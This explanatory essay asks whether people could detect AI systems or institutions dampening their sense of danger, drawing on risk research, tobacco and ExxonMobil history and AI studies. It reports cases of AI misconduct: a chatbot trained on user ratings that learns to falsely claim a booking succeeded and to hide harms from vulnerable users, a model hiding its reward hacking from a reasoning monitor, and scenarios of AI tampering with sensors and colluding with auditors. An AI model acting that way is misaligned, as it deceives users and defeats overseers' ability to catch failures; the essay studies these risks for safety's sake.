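# Could people notice if AI systems were suppressing their sense of danger?

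## What does it mean to suppress alarm, and how does it differ from lying?

To suppress alarm is to lower people's concern about a danger below what the available evidence warrants. A lie can do this, as when an official declares a poisoned well clean. Selection, ranking, framing and reassurance can also do it without any false statement, so a fact-checker may find nothing to correct. Risk researchers have asked since the 1980s why public worry is so often out of proportion to the actual danger. That question now also involves feeds, search engines and AI assistants, which select much of what people read. They have become a large part of the information environment, which is everything through which a person learns about the world, including the news and other people.

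Webler, in *Risk Perception*, defines a risk as the chance that a specific threat will cause a specific harm, and risk perceptions as people's personal opinions about how likely and how serious that harm is. Alarm is risk perception strong enough to make someone seek information, speak up or act. Stated worry and readiness to act usually rise together, but not always. *Contributions of the radonorm project to European and international radiation protection research* describes a Slovenian survey about radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into houses. People rated the risk higher when researchers called radon an "indoor air pollutant" than when they called it a "naturally occurring gas", but the second wording produced a stronger intention to test for it. A poll that measures only worry can therefore miss a change in what people would do.

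### Why people depend on relayed warnings

Radon has no smell, taste or colour, so a householder can find it only by measuring. According to *Beyond Communication and Risk in a Post-Pandemic World*, it is the leading cause of lung cancer among non-smokers and accounts for between 3% and 14% of all lung cancers, depending on the country and the method of calculation. Public awareness of radon is nonetheless low.

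People rely almost entirely on what others tell them about a danger like this. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) starts from the older philosophical point that no individual has the time or means to master every subject, so everyone relies on the testimony of scientists, journalists and other experts. When there is little testimony, people also look at what their neighbours do. *Radon Risk and Remediation* describes an Irish district where one house had 245 times the national reference level of radon. Residents said they would not test for it because others in the community did not.

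The best-known account of how warnings grow or shrink on their way to the public is the social amplification of risk framework. *The Social Amplification of Risk* (Kasperson, Renn and colleagues, 1988) proposed it mainly to explain why events that experts rate as minor can set off enormous reactions, which is the opposite of suppression. The framework borrows from communications theory the idea that a risk event gives off signals, which pass through "stations". These include the scientist who assesses the risk, the agency that manages it, the news media, campaign groups, opinion leaders, friends and colleagues. Each station strengthens some signals, weakens or drops others, and sends on a new message. The person at the end of the chain is a station too, since people process only a fraction of what reaches them. A later review, *The social amplification of risk framework* (Kasperson, Webler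 and colleagues, 2022), added social media platforms to the list. An AI assistant that reads ten articles and writes one answer also fits the description.

Attenuation is the weakening of a signal along this route, whether or not anyone intends it. The examples from 1988 are radon, smoking, driving without a seat belt and the carcinogenic aflatoxins in peanut butter, all of them serious, well documented and of little interest to the public at the time. Attenuation can begin before journalists hear of a hazard. In 1984 the US Environmental Protection Agency assessed the fumigant ethylene dibromide amid intense public concern about food and groundwater. It concentrated on those two sources of exposure, although it knew that leaded petrol also put significant amounts of the chemical into the air. The press and public therefore heard about tainted food and water from the start but not about the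 air, and no one had to lie for that to happen. Kasperson and colleagues also call attenuation indispensable, because people could not cope with daily life if they reacted to every hazard.

The framework is more useful as a vocabulary than as evidence. Some critics say it can't be tested, and most of the studies using it that the 2022 review counted are about amplification, not weakening. One experiment in the review that does bear on weakening is by Moussaïd and colleagues, who had people pass messages about a risk along chains of ten people. The messages grew shorter and less accurate along the way.

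### Six ways to lower alarm without a false statement

Suppose a town draws its water from twelve wells, and a solvent with no taste or smell has got into three of them. The solvent's concentration in those wells has been above the legal limit since March and is still rising. The water company has the test results. Every statement that residents receive in the table below is true.

| Operation | What happens in the town |
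|---|---|
| Leaving out | In its yearly letter the company gives the average for all twelve wells, which is under the limit, and does not mention the three. |
| Ranking down | A local reporter publishes the figures. A feed places the article so low that few residents scroll to it. |
| Burying | The company publishes everything, in a 300-page appendix, in unfamiliar units, on the day of an election. |
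| Reassuring | A spokesman says that the company runs 4,000 tests a year and that his own children drink the water. |
| Reframing | A resident asks an AI assistant about the solvent and learns that many older water supplies contain traces of it. |
| Delaying | The company waits for a second round of samples and announces the correct result in November. |

Leaving things out misleads people because they tend to treat the information they see as if nothing had been filtered out, a habit called selection neglect. *What's Left Unsaid?* (2026) examines news previews that are factual but still misleading. Their headlines mostly kept to the topic of the full article and shifted only its perspective, and restoring one missing condition or piece of background was often enough to prevent the wrong inference. *Reasoning About the Unsaid* (2025) sorts omissions in news into eight types, including "severity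 omission", which minimises perceived risks.

AI systems can slant a summary towards a goal while leaving out very few facts. *JANUS* (Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou, 2026) tested twelve language-model configurations on 160 invented scenarios, each with three favourable and three adverse facts about a decision, all true. Each model wrote one neutral summary and one on behalf of an institution with a goal, such as raising enrolment. The models included 99.6% of the adverse facts in the neutral summaries and 98.5% when they had a goal. With a goal, they also put the favourable fact first in a favourable-adverse pair about 11 percentage points more often, and all twelve shifted their wording towards the goal, as when a maximum cost of $8,900 becomes "just $8,900". These changes are modest, and another language model did the scoring, but someone checking the summaries against a list of facts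 would have passed nearly all of them.

Reassurance is less dependable, because its effect depends on who gives it and how. In *Agency Communication, Community Outrage, and Perception of Risk*, Sandman, Miller and colleagues (1993) gave New Jersey residents mock newspaper stories about leaking barrels of chemicals and had them rate the danger from 1 to 6. In both versions an official said there was no serious danger. The average rating was 2.65 when he gave a list of the chemicals to a cooperative meeting, and 4.96 when he refused to name them to an angry one. The researchers treat the technical information in the two stories as identical, but an official's refusal to name the chemicals is a reason to worry, so part of the gap may be sound inference. In a third experiment, about a chemical spill, the official's conduct and the neighbours' reactions differed less between versions and had only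 a small effect. However, making the spill about 100,000 times worse did not change how worried readers said they would be. If that holds outside the laboratory, a company that wants to keep a town calm gains more from treating residents courteously than from falsifying its figures.

Tactless reassurance can heighten alarm. Kasperson and colleagues expected this to happen, for example, when regulators say that a contaminant in the water supply carries only a very low risk compared with other risks. Residents may conclude that the managers do not care about the people who will be harmed. Burying information can also backfire. Lyytimäki, Assmuth and Hildén (2011), in *Unrecognized, concealed, or forgotten*, describe organisations that hide information in technical language while appearing open. They add that such attempts can make an issue stick in memory, as happened with mad cow disease in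 Europe.

Delay is the hardest of the six to condemn. Lyytimäki and colleagues accept that withholding a finding for a time may be justified when it is incomplete or hard to interpret. The water company may honestly want its second round of samples. But public interest can fade while the research goes on, and then nobody acts on the result.

### The difference from lying

A liar asserts something he believes to be false. Psychologists call the use of true statements to mislead "paltering." Yi (2026), in *RCMN*, offers a definition that covers both: a message misleads to the extent that the interpretation it encourages differs from the one the evidence justifies, whether or not its sentences are true. Yi studied a collection of messages that fact-checkers had investigated and found that fabrication or alteration was the main mechanism in only about 16% of the misleading ones. Unsupported inference,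 exaggeration and omission were each more common.

Suppressing alarm fits this definition only in part. It always pushes towards calm, which people don't usually associate with misleading messages. In Yi's collection, 58% of the misleading messages were highly emotional and 14% were low-key. These figures may reflect how fact-checkers choose claims as much as what misleading messages are generally like, because fact-checkers tend to take up claims that have already attracted attention, and a soothing half-truth about a water supply attracts little.

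Ranking warnings down or delaying them can also suppress alarm without any misleading message. Every article in a resident's feed can give an accurate impression of its own subject while the feed as a whole leaves the resident believing that the water is fine. The impression left by the entire information environment has to match the evidence, and checking single messages cannot establish that it does.

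### A weaker signal or a higher threshold

Residents can stay quiet because little evidence reaches them, or because they have come to need more evidence before they react. Signal detection theory, which engineers and psychologists developed in the 1950s for problems such as spotting aircraft on radar, distinguishes these explanations. Reacting to contaminated water is a hit, failing to react to it is a miss, and reacting to clean water is a false alarm.

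Suppose the worrying evidence that reaches the town each month can be measured as a number. The number is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and its mean is 0 when the water is clean and 2 when it is contaminated. Residents react when the number exceeds 1. The first row of the table shows the outcome for 100 contaminated months and 100 clean ones. In the second row, the mean in contaminated months is only 1. In the third, the mean is 2 again, but residents don't react until the number exceeds 2.

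| | Hits | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 84 | 16 | 16 |
| Weaker signal | 50 | 50 | 16 |
| Higher threshold | 50 | 50 | 2 |

With either change, the town loses 34 warnings in a hundred, and you can tell which change happened only from the false alarms. Leaving out the results from the three wells weakens the signal. Telling people for years that water scares come to nothing raises the threshold. Less obviously, a feed that demotes all worrying posts, sound or unsound, is mathematically the same as a higher threshold, because it lowers the evidence by the same amount in clean and contaminated months. The feed's owner could truthfully point to a large fall in false alarms.

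### Why lower alarm is not enough to prove suppression

Reducing false alarm can benefit people. If a rumour spreads that all twelve wells are poisoned, telling people that nine are safe lowers their alarm and wrongs nobody. To call a fall in alarm suppression, we therefore need to know how much alarm the evidence warrants, and risk researchers are uneasy about specifying that.

Kasperson and colleagues denied in 1988 that there is a "true" risk which society then distorts, but critics answered that their framework still favours experts' estimates. Sandman and colleagues set out the view that trust, fairness and control are themselves components of risk. On that view, a resident who fears an evasive company more than the toxicology justifies is not simply making an error. Cantor and colleagues, whose work the 2022 review summarises, could use Kasperson's framework to understand why Americans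 reacted so weakly to the opioid crisis before 2011, but not to judge whether that reaction was appropriate.

The right threshold also depends on how bad each error would be. If clean and contaminated months are equally common, the starting threshold of 1 suits someone who minds a miss and a false alarm equally. A threshold of 2 is best only for someone who minds a false alarm about seven times as much as a miss. Few people would choose that threshold for drinking water, where a false alarm means buying some bottled water and a miss may harm their health. For other dangers, reasonable people will weigh the errors differently even when they agree about the evidence.

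Probably the most workable benchmark is how alarmed a person would be, given her own values, if she had seen all the available evidence in plain form. Suppression is the shortfall from that level. She can still hold the company's evasiveness against it, and her fear doesn't have to match an expert's figure. Because the benchmark is counterfactual, researchers can only approximate it. Giannouris and colleagues do so for single texts by comparing each slanted summary with the same model's neutral one, which works as long as the neutral one is fair. For whole populations, the usual substitute is to compare a hazard series, a repeated measurement of the danger itself, with a concern series, a repeated measurement of how worried people are.

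### Who might do it

An owner or a government with something to protect has an obvious motive to suppress alarm. It may pay for manufactured doubt, an organised effort to make an established danger look uncertain, or for a coordinated campaign, in which accounts or speakers follow a common plan while appearing independent. It may also mean well. Lyytimäki and colleagues note that people can sincerely think it best to withhold information to spare the public undue worry about small risks, and that several such judgements have proved wrong in hindsight.

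A company can also dampen alarm without intending to, as a side effect of optimising its system for some other goal, and even routine engineering can change what people learn. Klonick and DiResta (2026) report in *Invisible Source Skew* that Reddit's share of the citations in ChatGPT's search answers fell from 3.83% to about 0.5% between early and mid-August 2026. Nobody outside OpenAI knows for certain why, and nothing suggests that the change had to do with danger. But if people in the town had been comparing their symptoms on Reddit, an assistant's answers about the water would probably have drawn on those posts far less after such a change, even though no one had decided to hide them.

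The remaining possibility is that an AI system lowers alarm for its own ends, for instance to keep people from restricting it. No one has observed this, but Marchal and colleagues foresee behaviour that would be enough to do it. In their account, an agent might decide that some information is too distressing for its user, and several agents might together produce material that seems to come from many independent sources.

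A resident would have the same experience in every case, because the article about the wells would not appear. An audit, a systematic test of what a feed or an AI system shows or says, could reveal that the article was missing. Measuring how its absence affected people's worry requires a holdout group, which is a randomly chosen set of people whom the company keeps off the system or off a change to it. Usually, only the company can set one up.

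## How could AI systems come to dampen alarm?

The idea that AI systems could lower people's alarm without anyone intending it goes back to Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019). Christiano works on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want. The essay distinguishes goals that are easy to measure from goals that are not. For example, it is easier to reduce reported crime than to prevent crime, and easier to reduce someone's feeling of uncertainty than to increase her knowledge. Machine learning widens this gap because it can try a huge number of strategies and keep whichever ones improve the measured number.

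One of Christiano's examples is law enforcement that aims for fewer complaints and a greater reported sense of security. At first this may work well enough, because safer streets lead to fewer complaints and people can correct the measure when it goes wrong. Eventually, he expects, the numbers will improve mainly because automated systems hide failures, suppress complaints and manipulate citizens. There may never be a moment when everyone agrees that something has gone wrong, because the systems are also optimising to "appear to be prosperous".

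Human organisations already dampen alarm in a milder way. *Clarifying "What failure looks like"* (Clarke, 2020) describes CompStat, a system US police departments use to track crime, which affects officers' pay and promotion. It made cities much safer at first, but it also led officers to under-report crime. In one year New York's reported crime rate was down 80%, while officers said in interviews that the real fall was about 40%. People eventually caught the under-reporting, but Clarke thought a machine-learning system doing the same might be harder to catch. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, replied that such systems are easier to inspect than human brains. Another reader pointed out that you can at least ask a newspaper editor why a story is on the front page.

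### A system rewarded for less reported worry

The mechanism is easiest to see in the town with three contaminated wells. Suppose the wells supply 1,000 households, 40% of them learn enough to worry, and a quarter of the worried households complain each month. The water company receives 1,000 × 0.4 × 0.25 = 100 complaints a month. It puts an automated system in charge of both maintenance and customer service and tells it to minimise reported worry at reasonable cost. Specifically, the system minimises the monthly cost of its actions plus £1,000 per complaint.

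The system can use filters, which cost £60,000 a month, remove the solvent and end the complaints. It can make the company's chatbot reply more soothingly, which costs £1,000 and halves the share of households that worry. It can also lengthen the complaint form, which also costs £1,000 and halves the share of worried households that complain.

| Actions | Complaints | Cost of actions | Total to be minimised |
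|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | £0 | £100,000 |
| Filters | 0 | £60,000 | £60,000 |
| Soothing replies | 50 | £1,000 | £51,000 |
| Soothing replies and longer form | 25 | £2,000 | £27,000 |
| All three | 0 | £62,000 | £62,000 |

If the system controlled only the filters, it would install them, because they would save £100,000 worth of complaints. Once it also controls the chatbot and the form, it gets the best total by changing those two and leaving the solvent in the water. After those cheaper changes, the filters would save only £25,000 worth of complaints, which is less than they cost.

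The system can learn to dampen alarm without any concept of deception. It can try different replies on different residents, count the complaints and keep the reply that produces the fewest. Clumsy reassurance can heighten worry, as Sandman and colleagues found with their evasive official, but trial and error would eliminate the clumsy replies.

I chose numbers that make suppression the best option under the system's objective, but it isn't always. If the company could close the three wells for £10,000 a month, the system would close them. If the wells were clean, the soothing replies would correct a mistaken fear. The objective doesn't distinguish these cases because it has no term for the solvent.

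Suppose the company tries to fix this by also charging the system £100,000 for every month in which a sensor finds too much solvent. Filters are then much cheaper, at £60,000 against £127,000 for leaving the solvent there. But if the system can spend £5,000 to have the samples taken just after someone has flushed the wells, it can leave the solvent there for a total of £32,000.

### When every sensor reports good news

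In 2021 Christiano published a short story about a society that keeps repairing its oversight of AI after failures. An AI financial adviser puts its client into a Ponzi scheme, and a factory colludes with its auditors to report a great quarter. People respond sensibly by penalising fraud that comes to light later, auditing the auditors and installing more cameras, and for a long while this works. But machines come to build and maintain the cameras too, and the whole system has only ever aimed to ensure that nobody reports trouble. Eventually it breaks down without any report showing it, as machines tamper with the sensors, seize the data centres and stop or kill the people who try to intervene.

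In this scenario, people still get warnings but grow numb to them. They train watchdog systems to tell them what to fear, but a system trained to find frightening stories can always find one, so people can no longer tell real warnings from bogus ones. In terms of signal detection theory, the signal weakens and the threshold for alarm rises at the same time.

Christiano did not offer the story as a forecast. He said that in the story, alignment is somewhat harder and the outcome worse than he expects, although society handles AI more competently.

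Several readers doubted that so many systems could keep up the illusion together. One asked why an inspecting system couldn't earn a large reward by exposing the others. Christiano agreed that people would train systems to explain risks, and that this would work for any danger people can understand once someone points it out. His scenario depends on dangers that people can't judge even after they are pointed out. It doesn't require a conspiracy, because systems that constantly compete with one another will still tend to delude humans if many of them would score better that way.

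I think the readers' objection is strong for a danger like the solvent, which any rival laboratory can find by testing a sample. It is weaker for a danger that arises from the interaction of thousands of automated systems. The objection also assumes that someone rewards the rival for speaking up. If the owner of a second chatbot also wants fewer complaints, that owner has the same reason to make it soothing.

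In a 2019 essay, Christiano mentions another way people could lose warnings, even if nobody hides anything. If people are good at stopping small failures early, there may be no medium-sized failures to alert them before a large one.

The violent ending of the 2021 story raises a different objection, that dampened alarm is only an early symptom of AI systems seeking power. According to the second half of the 2019 essay, a system that seeks influence would do well in training, because performing well is a way to gain influence, and early on it would look as innocuous as possible. It might even "try to help people feel happy". Christiano sees no clear line between a measure that has broken down completely and a system that was never pursuing the measure. Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, commented on Clarke's post that anyone who wants economic, political or military gain has strong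 reasons to build general systems that plan far ahead, and that such systems will eventually converge on extremely malicious strategies. If she is right, AI systems might not stay merely soothing for long.

Dampening does not require such systems, though. Clarke imagines an automated police service that has to minimise complaints by the end of the day. A long campaign to convince the public that complaining is pointless would not help, but the service might give better protection to people who don't file complaints. The water company's system is similarly limited, and suppression on that scale should be much easier to catch. The objection mostly succeeds against the version in which no report ever contradicts the good news, because that version does depend on systems powerful enough to control the evidence.

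Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose influence over society without any coordinated power-seeking by AI. As part of this argument, they treat culture as a population of competing ideas and habits. Until now these have needed human hosts, so a habit that badly damaged its community tended to disappear as that community lost out to others. As AI systems write, select and pass on more of what people read, ideas depend less on the welfare of the people who hold them. On this view, a habit of ignoring bad water could survive harm that would once have ended it.

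Kulveit and colleagues also ask whether people would notice the process and coordinate to stop it, and they answer "not necessarily". Companies that gain from replacing people can spend the gains on shaping policy and public opinion, while the economy looks healthy by the usual measures. However, they expect faster cultural change to produce more compelling conspiracy theories and more polarising political narratives, which often raise alarm. Their argument therefore gives more reason to expect alarm to stop matching the actual danger than to expect it to fall. The argument is a prediction, and they do not measure the effect.

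### Experiments in which training changes the user

One assumption behind these scenarios, which researchers have tested, is that a system trained on people's responses may improve its score by changing the people. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) considers a news recommender scored on how accurately it predicts clicks. The recommender can raise its score by getting better at predicting or by changing its audience so that clicks are easier to predict. The incentive to change the audience exists whenever some readers are more predictable than others. It can stay hidden, meaning the recommender never learns to act on it, if training ignores the later effects of each choice.

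Krueger and colleagues built simple tests to find out what reveals such an incentive. In one, a program plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Cooperating loses it half a point now and gains it a full point in the next round. A program trained to maximise only the current round's points should never cooperate, and with ordinary training it almost never did. The researchers then added an outer loop, which trains many copies in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Many of the resulting programs cooperated, although the scoring had not changed. Programs trained with Q-learning, a common learning method, ended up cooperating most of the time in three of five runs even without an outer loop.

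They also simulated a news site where showing an article makes readers more interested in similar ones, and where readers who dislike what they see come back less often. With the outer loop, the recommender became accurate sooner, but the readers' interests and the mix of readers also changed faster. The researchers had built some change into the simulation, so the experiment shows only how much the training method added. To counter this effect, they rotated the programs among copies of the environment so that none could benefit from its own earlier choices. This nearly eliminated the problem in the simple tests but did not work well on the news site.

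A company that compares versions of its feed every few months and keeps the most successful one is running something like an outer loop by hand. If calm readers were more predictable, the company could end up choosing versions that make readers calmer, without any engineer intending it.

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) measured what the reader might lose from such a change. Their simulated users gradually adopt tastes that the recommender can satisfy easily. One recommender maximised engagement with the next item, and another maximised it over a longer sequence. The results below are averages over 1,000 simulated users.

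| Recommender | Engagement | Value of the same choices by users' original tastes |
|---|---|---|
| Next item only | 5.71 | 1.99 |
| Longer sequence | 7.49 | −0.08 |
| Longer sequence, with a penalty for shifting tastes | 5.28 | 6.21 |

A company looking only at engagement would pick the second recommender, whose users ended up choosing things that were worthless by their original tastes. The researchers designed the simulation so that manipulation would increase engagement, and they say they cannot guarantee the same result with real people.

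To decide which changes to blame on the recommender, Carroll and colleagues would ideally compare each user with one who could see and digest all the available content. Nobody can observe such a user, so they substituted one who receives random selections. The benchmark for suppression is close to their ideal, since it is how alarmed a person would be after seeing all the evidence. Random selections are a weak substitute for that benchmark if the supply of content is slanted, because the selections will be slanted too.

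In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) took Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that had already been through safety training, and trained it further on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of its conversations with users simulated by other language models. In one setting, a user asks the model to book a ticket, and the booking tool fails without the user seeing it. Users tended to give bad ratings when the model admitted the error, so it learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to steer the user away from the trip by asking about the weather.

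In another setting, users wondered whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. Those who went ahead had a good experience at first and rated the rest of the conversation more highly. The model learned to leave out the negative consequences, which made users much more likely to go ahead. It suppressed alarm by omission, though nobody had instructed it to. Williams and colleagues concede that the set-up is unrealistic because every user who chooses the harmful action enjoys it.

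They therefore also ran a therapy-like setting in which as few as 2% of users were open to manipulation. The model learned to recognise those users from background details and encouraged their harmful plans, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. An auditor posing as an ordinary user would have found little wrong. The manipulative models often scored no worse than the original on standard tests for flattery and toxicity. Mixing safety examples into the training improved scores on such tests but did not reduce the harmful behaviour much. Using another language model to filter out bad conversations worked somewhat better but sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

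Companies do not usually train AI systems to minimise complaints. They mostly train feeds to increase engagement, which often favours alarming content. They have mainly trained assistants on the ratings of paid annotators, although Williams and colleagues report growing interest in using customers' ratings. Training on ratings teaches a system to produce whatever its raters reward, so it will produce undue calm only where raters prefer calm. There are probably many such cases. Someone who asks an assistant whether her tap water is safe usually hopes to hear that it is, much as the simulated travellers hoped to hear that they had a ticket.

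### A penalty that removed the warning

The clearest measurement of an AI system continuing a behaviour after the warning signs disappear comes from Google, though these signs warn engineers rather than the public. Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers monitor this text for signs of misconduct such as reward hacking, in which a model earns a good score through a shortcut that defeats the purpose of the task.

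Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally reached the model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the measurements from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent, while signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

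If the 26% rise reflects the true number of shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts at the beginning there were 126 at the end, and the number of silent ones rose from 11 to 46. But an engineer who tracked only the wording would have thought the problem had shrunk by more than half.

The model faced the same trade-off as the water company. It could avoid the penalty by dropping either the shortcut or the mention of it. Only the shortcut helped its score, so it lost less by dropping the mention. In a similar run where the reasoning was hidden from the penalty, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which supports this explanation. Google's data come from a small run that was not part of any production model, so they do not show how common the effect is. Google could detect the effect because it had a second measurement, taken from the solutions themselves, which served as a hazard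 series.

### Reassurance on instruction

An owner or a government could also use AI to dampen alarm on purpose. The operator of an assistant can give it standing instructions that apply to every conversation, and a water company could include one about keeping customers calm. Language models readily follow such hints, as Giannouris and colleagues found with their slanted summaries.

Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to give states unprecedented influence over culture and behaviour, which could make it harder for citizens to coordinate. They point out that even totalitarian states have so far needed people to staff their security services. A ministry that wants to play down an epidemic has likewise needed press officers and censors, some of whom may refuse or talk to a journalist. Adjusting millions of an AI assistant's answers takes far fewer people. Someone still has to write the instruction,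 though, and a leak or a court order could bring it to light. If ratings had instead taught the model to play down danger, there would be no such document to find.

Outsiders might be able to produce that kind of habit on purpose. Williams and colleagues note that some users may rate answers strategically to steer a model towards harmful behaviour. For example, a solvent manufacturer could organise customers to give high ratings to soothing answers about its product, and the AI company's own training could then teach the model to give more of them. Anyone who investigated the AI company would find many high ratings but no order to reassure people.

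## How have industries and governments kept people calm about real dangers?

Cigarette companies, an oil company and the Chinese government have all worked to keep people calm without AI. Researchers have since established much of what each hid, how they hid it and how it came to light.

### Tobacco

In December 1952, *Reader's Digest*, then the world's most widely circulated publication, ran an article called "Cancer by the Carton" about the growing evidence that cigarettes cause lung cancer. Six months later, doctors at the Sloan-Kettering hospital in New York completed a study in which mice painted with cigarette tar developed malignant tumours, and newspapers reported it. Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner (2018) recount this history in *How to Beat Science and Influence People*, drawing on the work of the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway.

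In mid-December 1953, the heads of most big American cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York. According to PBS's *A Council of War*, they believed that research on smoking and disease could threaten their industry's existence. With the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton, they founded the Tobacco Industry Research Committee, which would insist that nobody had proved that smoking causes disease. TobaccoTactics' *Hill & Knowlton* recounts that the companies also placed an advertisement in more than 400 newspapers, promising to explore the science and look after their customers.

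The committee hired a prominent geneticist to run it. In 1954 it sent nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policymakers a pamphlet that stressed the studies that suited the industry and questioned the others. Weatherall and colleagues call this selective sharing, because the committee picked out favourable studies that independent scientists had produced. The industry also used what they call biased production, which means paying for research and publishing it only when the result is welcome. Trinity College's *Conspiring to Fight Science* quotes the line "doubt is our product" from a 1969 proposal in the files of Brown & Williamson, a cigarette company.

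Some of the research that the tobacco industry promoted was excellent. The industry supported Wilhelm Hueper of the National Cancer Institute, who showed convincingly that asbestos causes lung cancer. Cigarette companies didn't object to that finding, because people who blamed a case of lung cancer on asbestos didn't blame it on smoking.

*Reader's Digest* had already reported the danger of smoking, so the tobacco companies could not hide it. Instead, they hid that their own research had linked smoking to disease, and they presented the question as open when they had good reason to think it was not. The proof came about four decades after the Plaza meeting, when lawsuits in the 1990s made the companies' internal documents public.

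It is harder to say how much the campaign delayed action. Regulation might have been slow anyway, because smoking was part of ordinary life, including for doctors and legislators, and the companies gave a lot of money to politicians. Weatherall and colleagues therefore built a model to find out what selective sharing could do by itself.

### How genuine results can mislead

The model has scientists, policymakers and one propagandist. The question is whether a new option, B, is better than an old one, A, which succeeds half the time. For tobacco, A could be smoking, B could be quitting, and success could mean staying healthy for some period. In one version, B succeeds 55% of the time, but the scientists and policymakers know only that its rate is either 55% or 45%.

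Each round, every scientist who thinks B is probably better tries it ten times and shares the result with colleagues. Policymakers, who don't run trials, hear from some of the scientists and from the propagandist. All the results are real and unaltered, but the propagandist, who sees every one, passes on only those that make B look worse than A.

Policymakers update their beliefs by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence. A success is 55/45 times as likely when B is better as when it is worse, so each success multiplies the odds in B's favour by about 1.22, and each failure divides them by the same number. The total change in a policymaker's odds therefore depends only on how many more successes than failures they hear about.

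Suppose ten scientists get 3, 4, 4, 5, 5, 6, 6, 7, 7 and 8 successes. Together they get 55 successes in 100 trials, which matches B's true rate. A policymaker starts out 25% confident that B is better, the average starting point in the model. She listens to the two scientists who got 5 and 6, while the propagandist sends her the results of 3, 4 and 4.

| Results she takes into account | Successes | Successes minus failures | Her confidence that B is better |
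|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 25% |
| All ten | 55 of 100 | +10 | 71% |
| Her two scientists | 11 of 20 | +2 | 33% |
| Her two scientists and the propagandist's three results | 22 of 50 | −6 | 9% |
| All ten, and the propagandist's three again | 66 of 130 | +2 | 33% |

If the second round had the same results, someone who saw all ten would be 95% confident that B is better, while the policymaker would be 3% confident. She would have reasoned correctly from true reports, but those reports were an unrepresentative sample.

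The last row shows what happens if she hears all ten scientists and doesn't realise that the propagandist's three results are repeats. Weatherall and colleagues allow this double counting because repetition makes evidence more persuasive. When they ruled it out, the propagandist was less effective, especially against policymakers who listened to many scientists, but the overall pattern was similar.

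They ran the model about 1,000 times for each of many combinations of settings. Without a propagandist, the policymakers lagged slightly behind the scientists and mostly ended up with accurate beliefs. With a propagandist, policymakers often became nearly certain that A was better, even though every scientist was more than 99% sure that B was better.

The propagandist depends on honest studies that happen to give misleading results. When B succeeds 55% of the time, about 26% of ten-trial studies will have fewer than five successes, so a round of ten studies will include at least one misleading result about 95% of the time. If the scientists pool their 100 trials into one study, B will fall below half only about 13% of the time, and otherwise the propagandist usually has nothing to send. A bigger difference between A and B also makes misleading results rarer. But adding scientists can help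 the propagandist if each policymaker keeps listening to the same number of them, because there are then more misleading results to choose from.

Biased production, in which a company publishes only the favorable results from its own studies, also works, especially when the studies are tiny. A company that can afford 1,000 trials could run each one as a separate study and publish only the 450 or so in which B failed. But selectively sharing independent scientists' results is cheaper and harder to detect, and those results have the credibility of independent research. Fraud adds risk and is often less effective.

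A well-meaning journalist can have a similar but milder effect. From 1949 to 1987, the US Federal Communications Commission required broadcasters to present controversial subjects in a balanced way, which in practice meant giving each side roughly equal time. The tobacco industry used the rule to demand coverage. In the round above, a journalist who reports both the study with 7 successes and the one with 3 gives the policymaker two results that cancel out. In the simulations, policymakers who relied on such a journalist still moved towards the truth, but never faster than with randomly chosen results and often much more slowly. An AI assistant that reads ten studies and mentions two would have the same effect if it habitually chose one from each side.

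The policymakers in the model don't consider why someone is sending them these particular studies. A more suspicious person would discount the studies, but people often fail to do so. Weatherall and colleagues also accept that a model can't establish what happened with tobacco. Their model does undermine the idea that sensible people with access to true findings are safe from being misled, and the tobacco industry's pamphlet closely resembles the propaganda in the model.

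### ExxonMobil's forecasts

In 1977 James Black, a scientist at the oil company Exxon, privately briefed its management committee on global warming. One of his graphs showed carbon dioxide making the Earth hotter than it had been for at least 150,000 years. Exxon's scientists produced forecasts for decades afterward, some with models they built themselves.

Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes (2023), in *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections*, checked how accurate the company's forecasts were. They found 16 temperature projections from 1977 to 2003 in 32 internal documents and 72 scientific papers. Ten of the 16 matched the warming that followed, within statistical uncertainty. Twelve matched after they adjusted for actual changes in greenhouse gases and other influences on the climate. When they counted each graph or table once, instead of each scenario within it, ten of 12 matched.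 These counts give the study's headline range of 63% to 83%.

ExxonMobil's projections had an average skill score of 67%, where 100% is a perfect forecast and 0 is no better than assuming no warming. The average for 18 projections by academic and government scientists was 69%. The predictions that NASA scientist James Hansen presented to the US Congress in 1988 scored between 38% and 66%. ExxonMobil's earliest projection was poor and predicted too much warming, but on average the company expected 0.20°C of warming per decade, and the independent scientists expected 0.19°C.

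The company described the science very differently in public.

| Subject | Inside the company | In public |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability of models | A 1982 projection implied that 600 parts per million of carbon dioxide would bring 1.3°C more warming than 450. | In 2015 the chief executive, Rex Tillerson, said that the models were not good enough to tell the effects of 600 and 450 apart. |
| When human influence would show | Estimates from 1979 to 1985 centred on the year 2000, give or take five years. | In 2004 the company said that scientific uncertainties still limited judgements about the human role. |
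| Global cooling | The 1977 briefing pointed to exceptional warmth. | A 2001 press release recalled that people had been concerned about global cooling in the 1970s. |
| Limits on burning carbon | Five studies estimated how much the world could emit while keeping warming or carbon dioxide down. | Supran and colleagues know of no attempt to alert investors or the public to the limit. |

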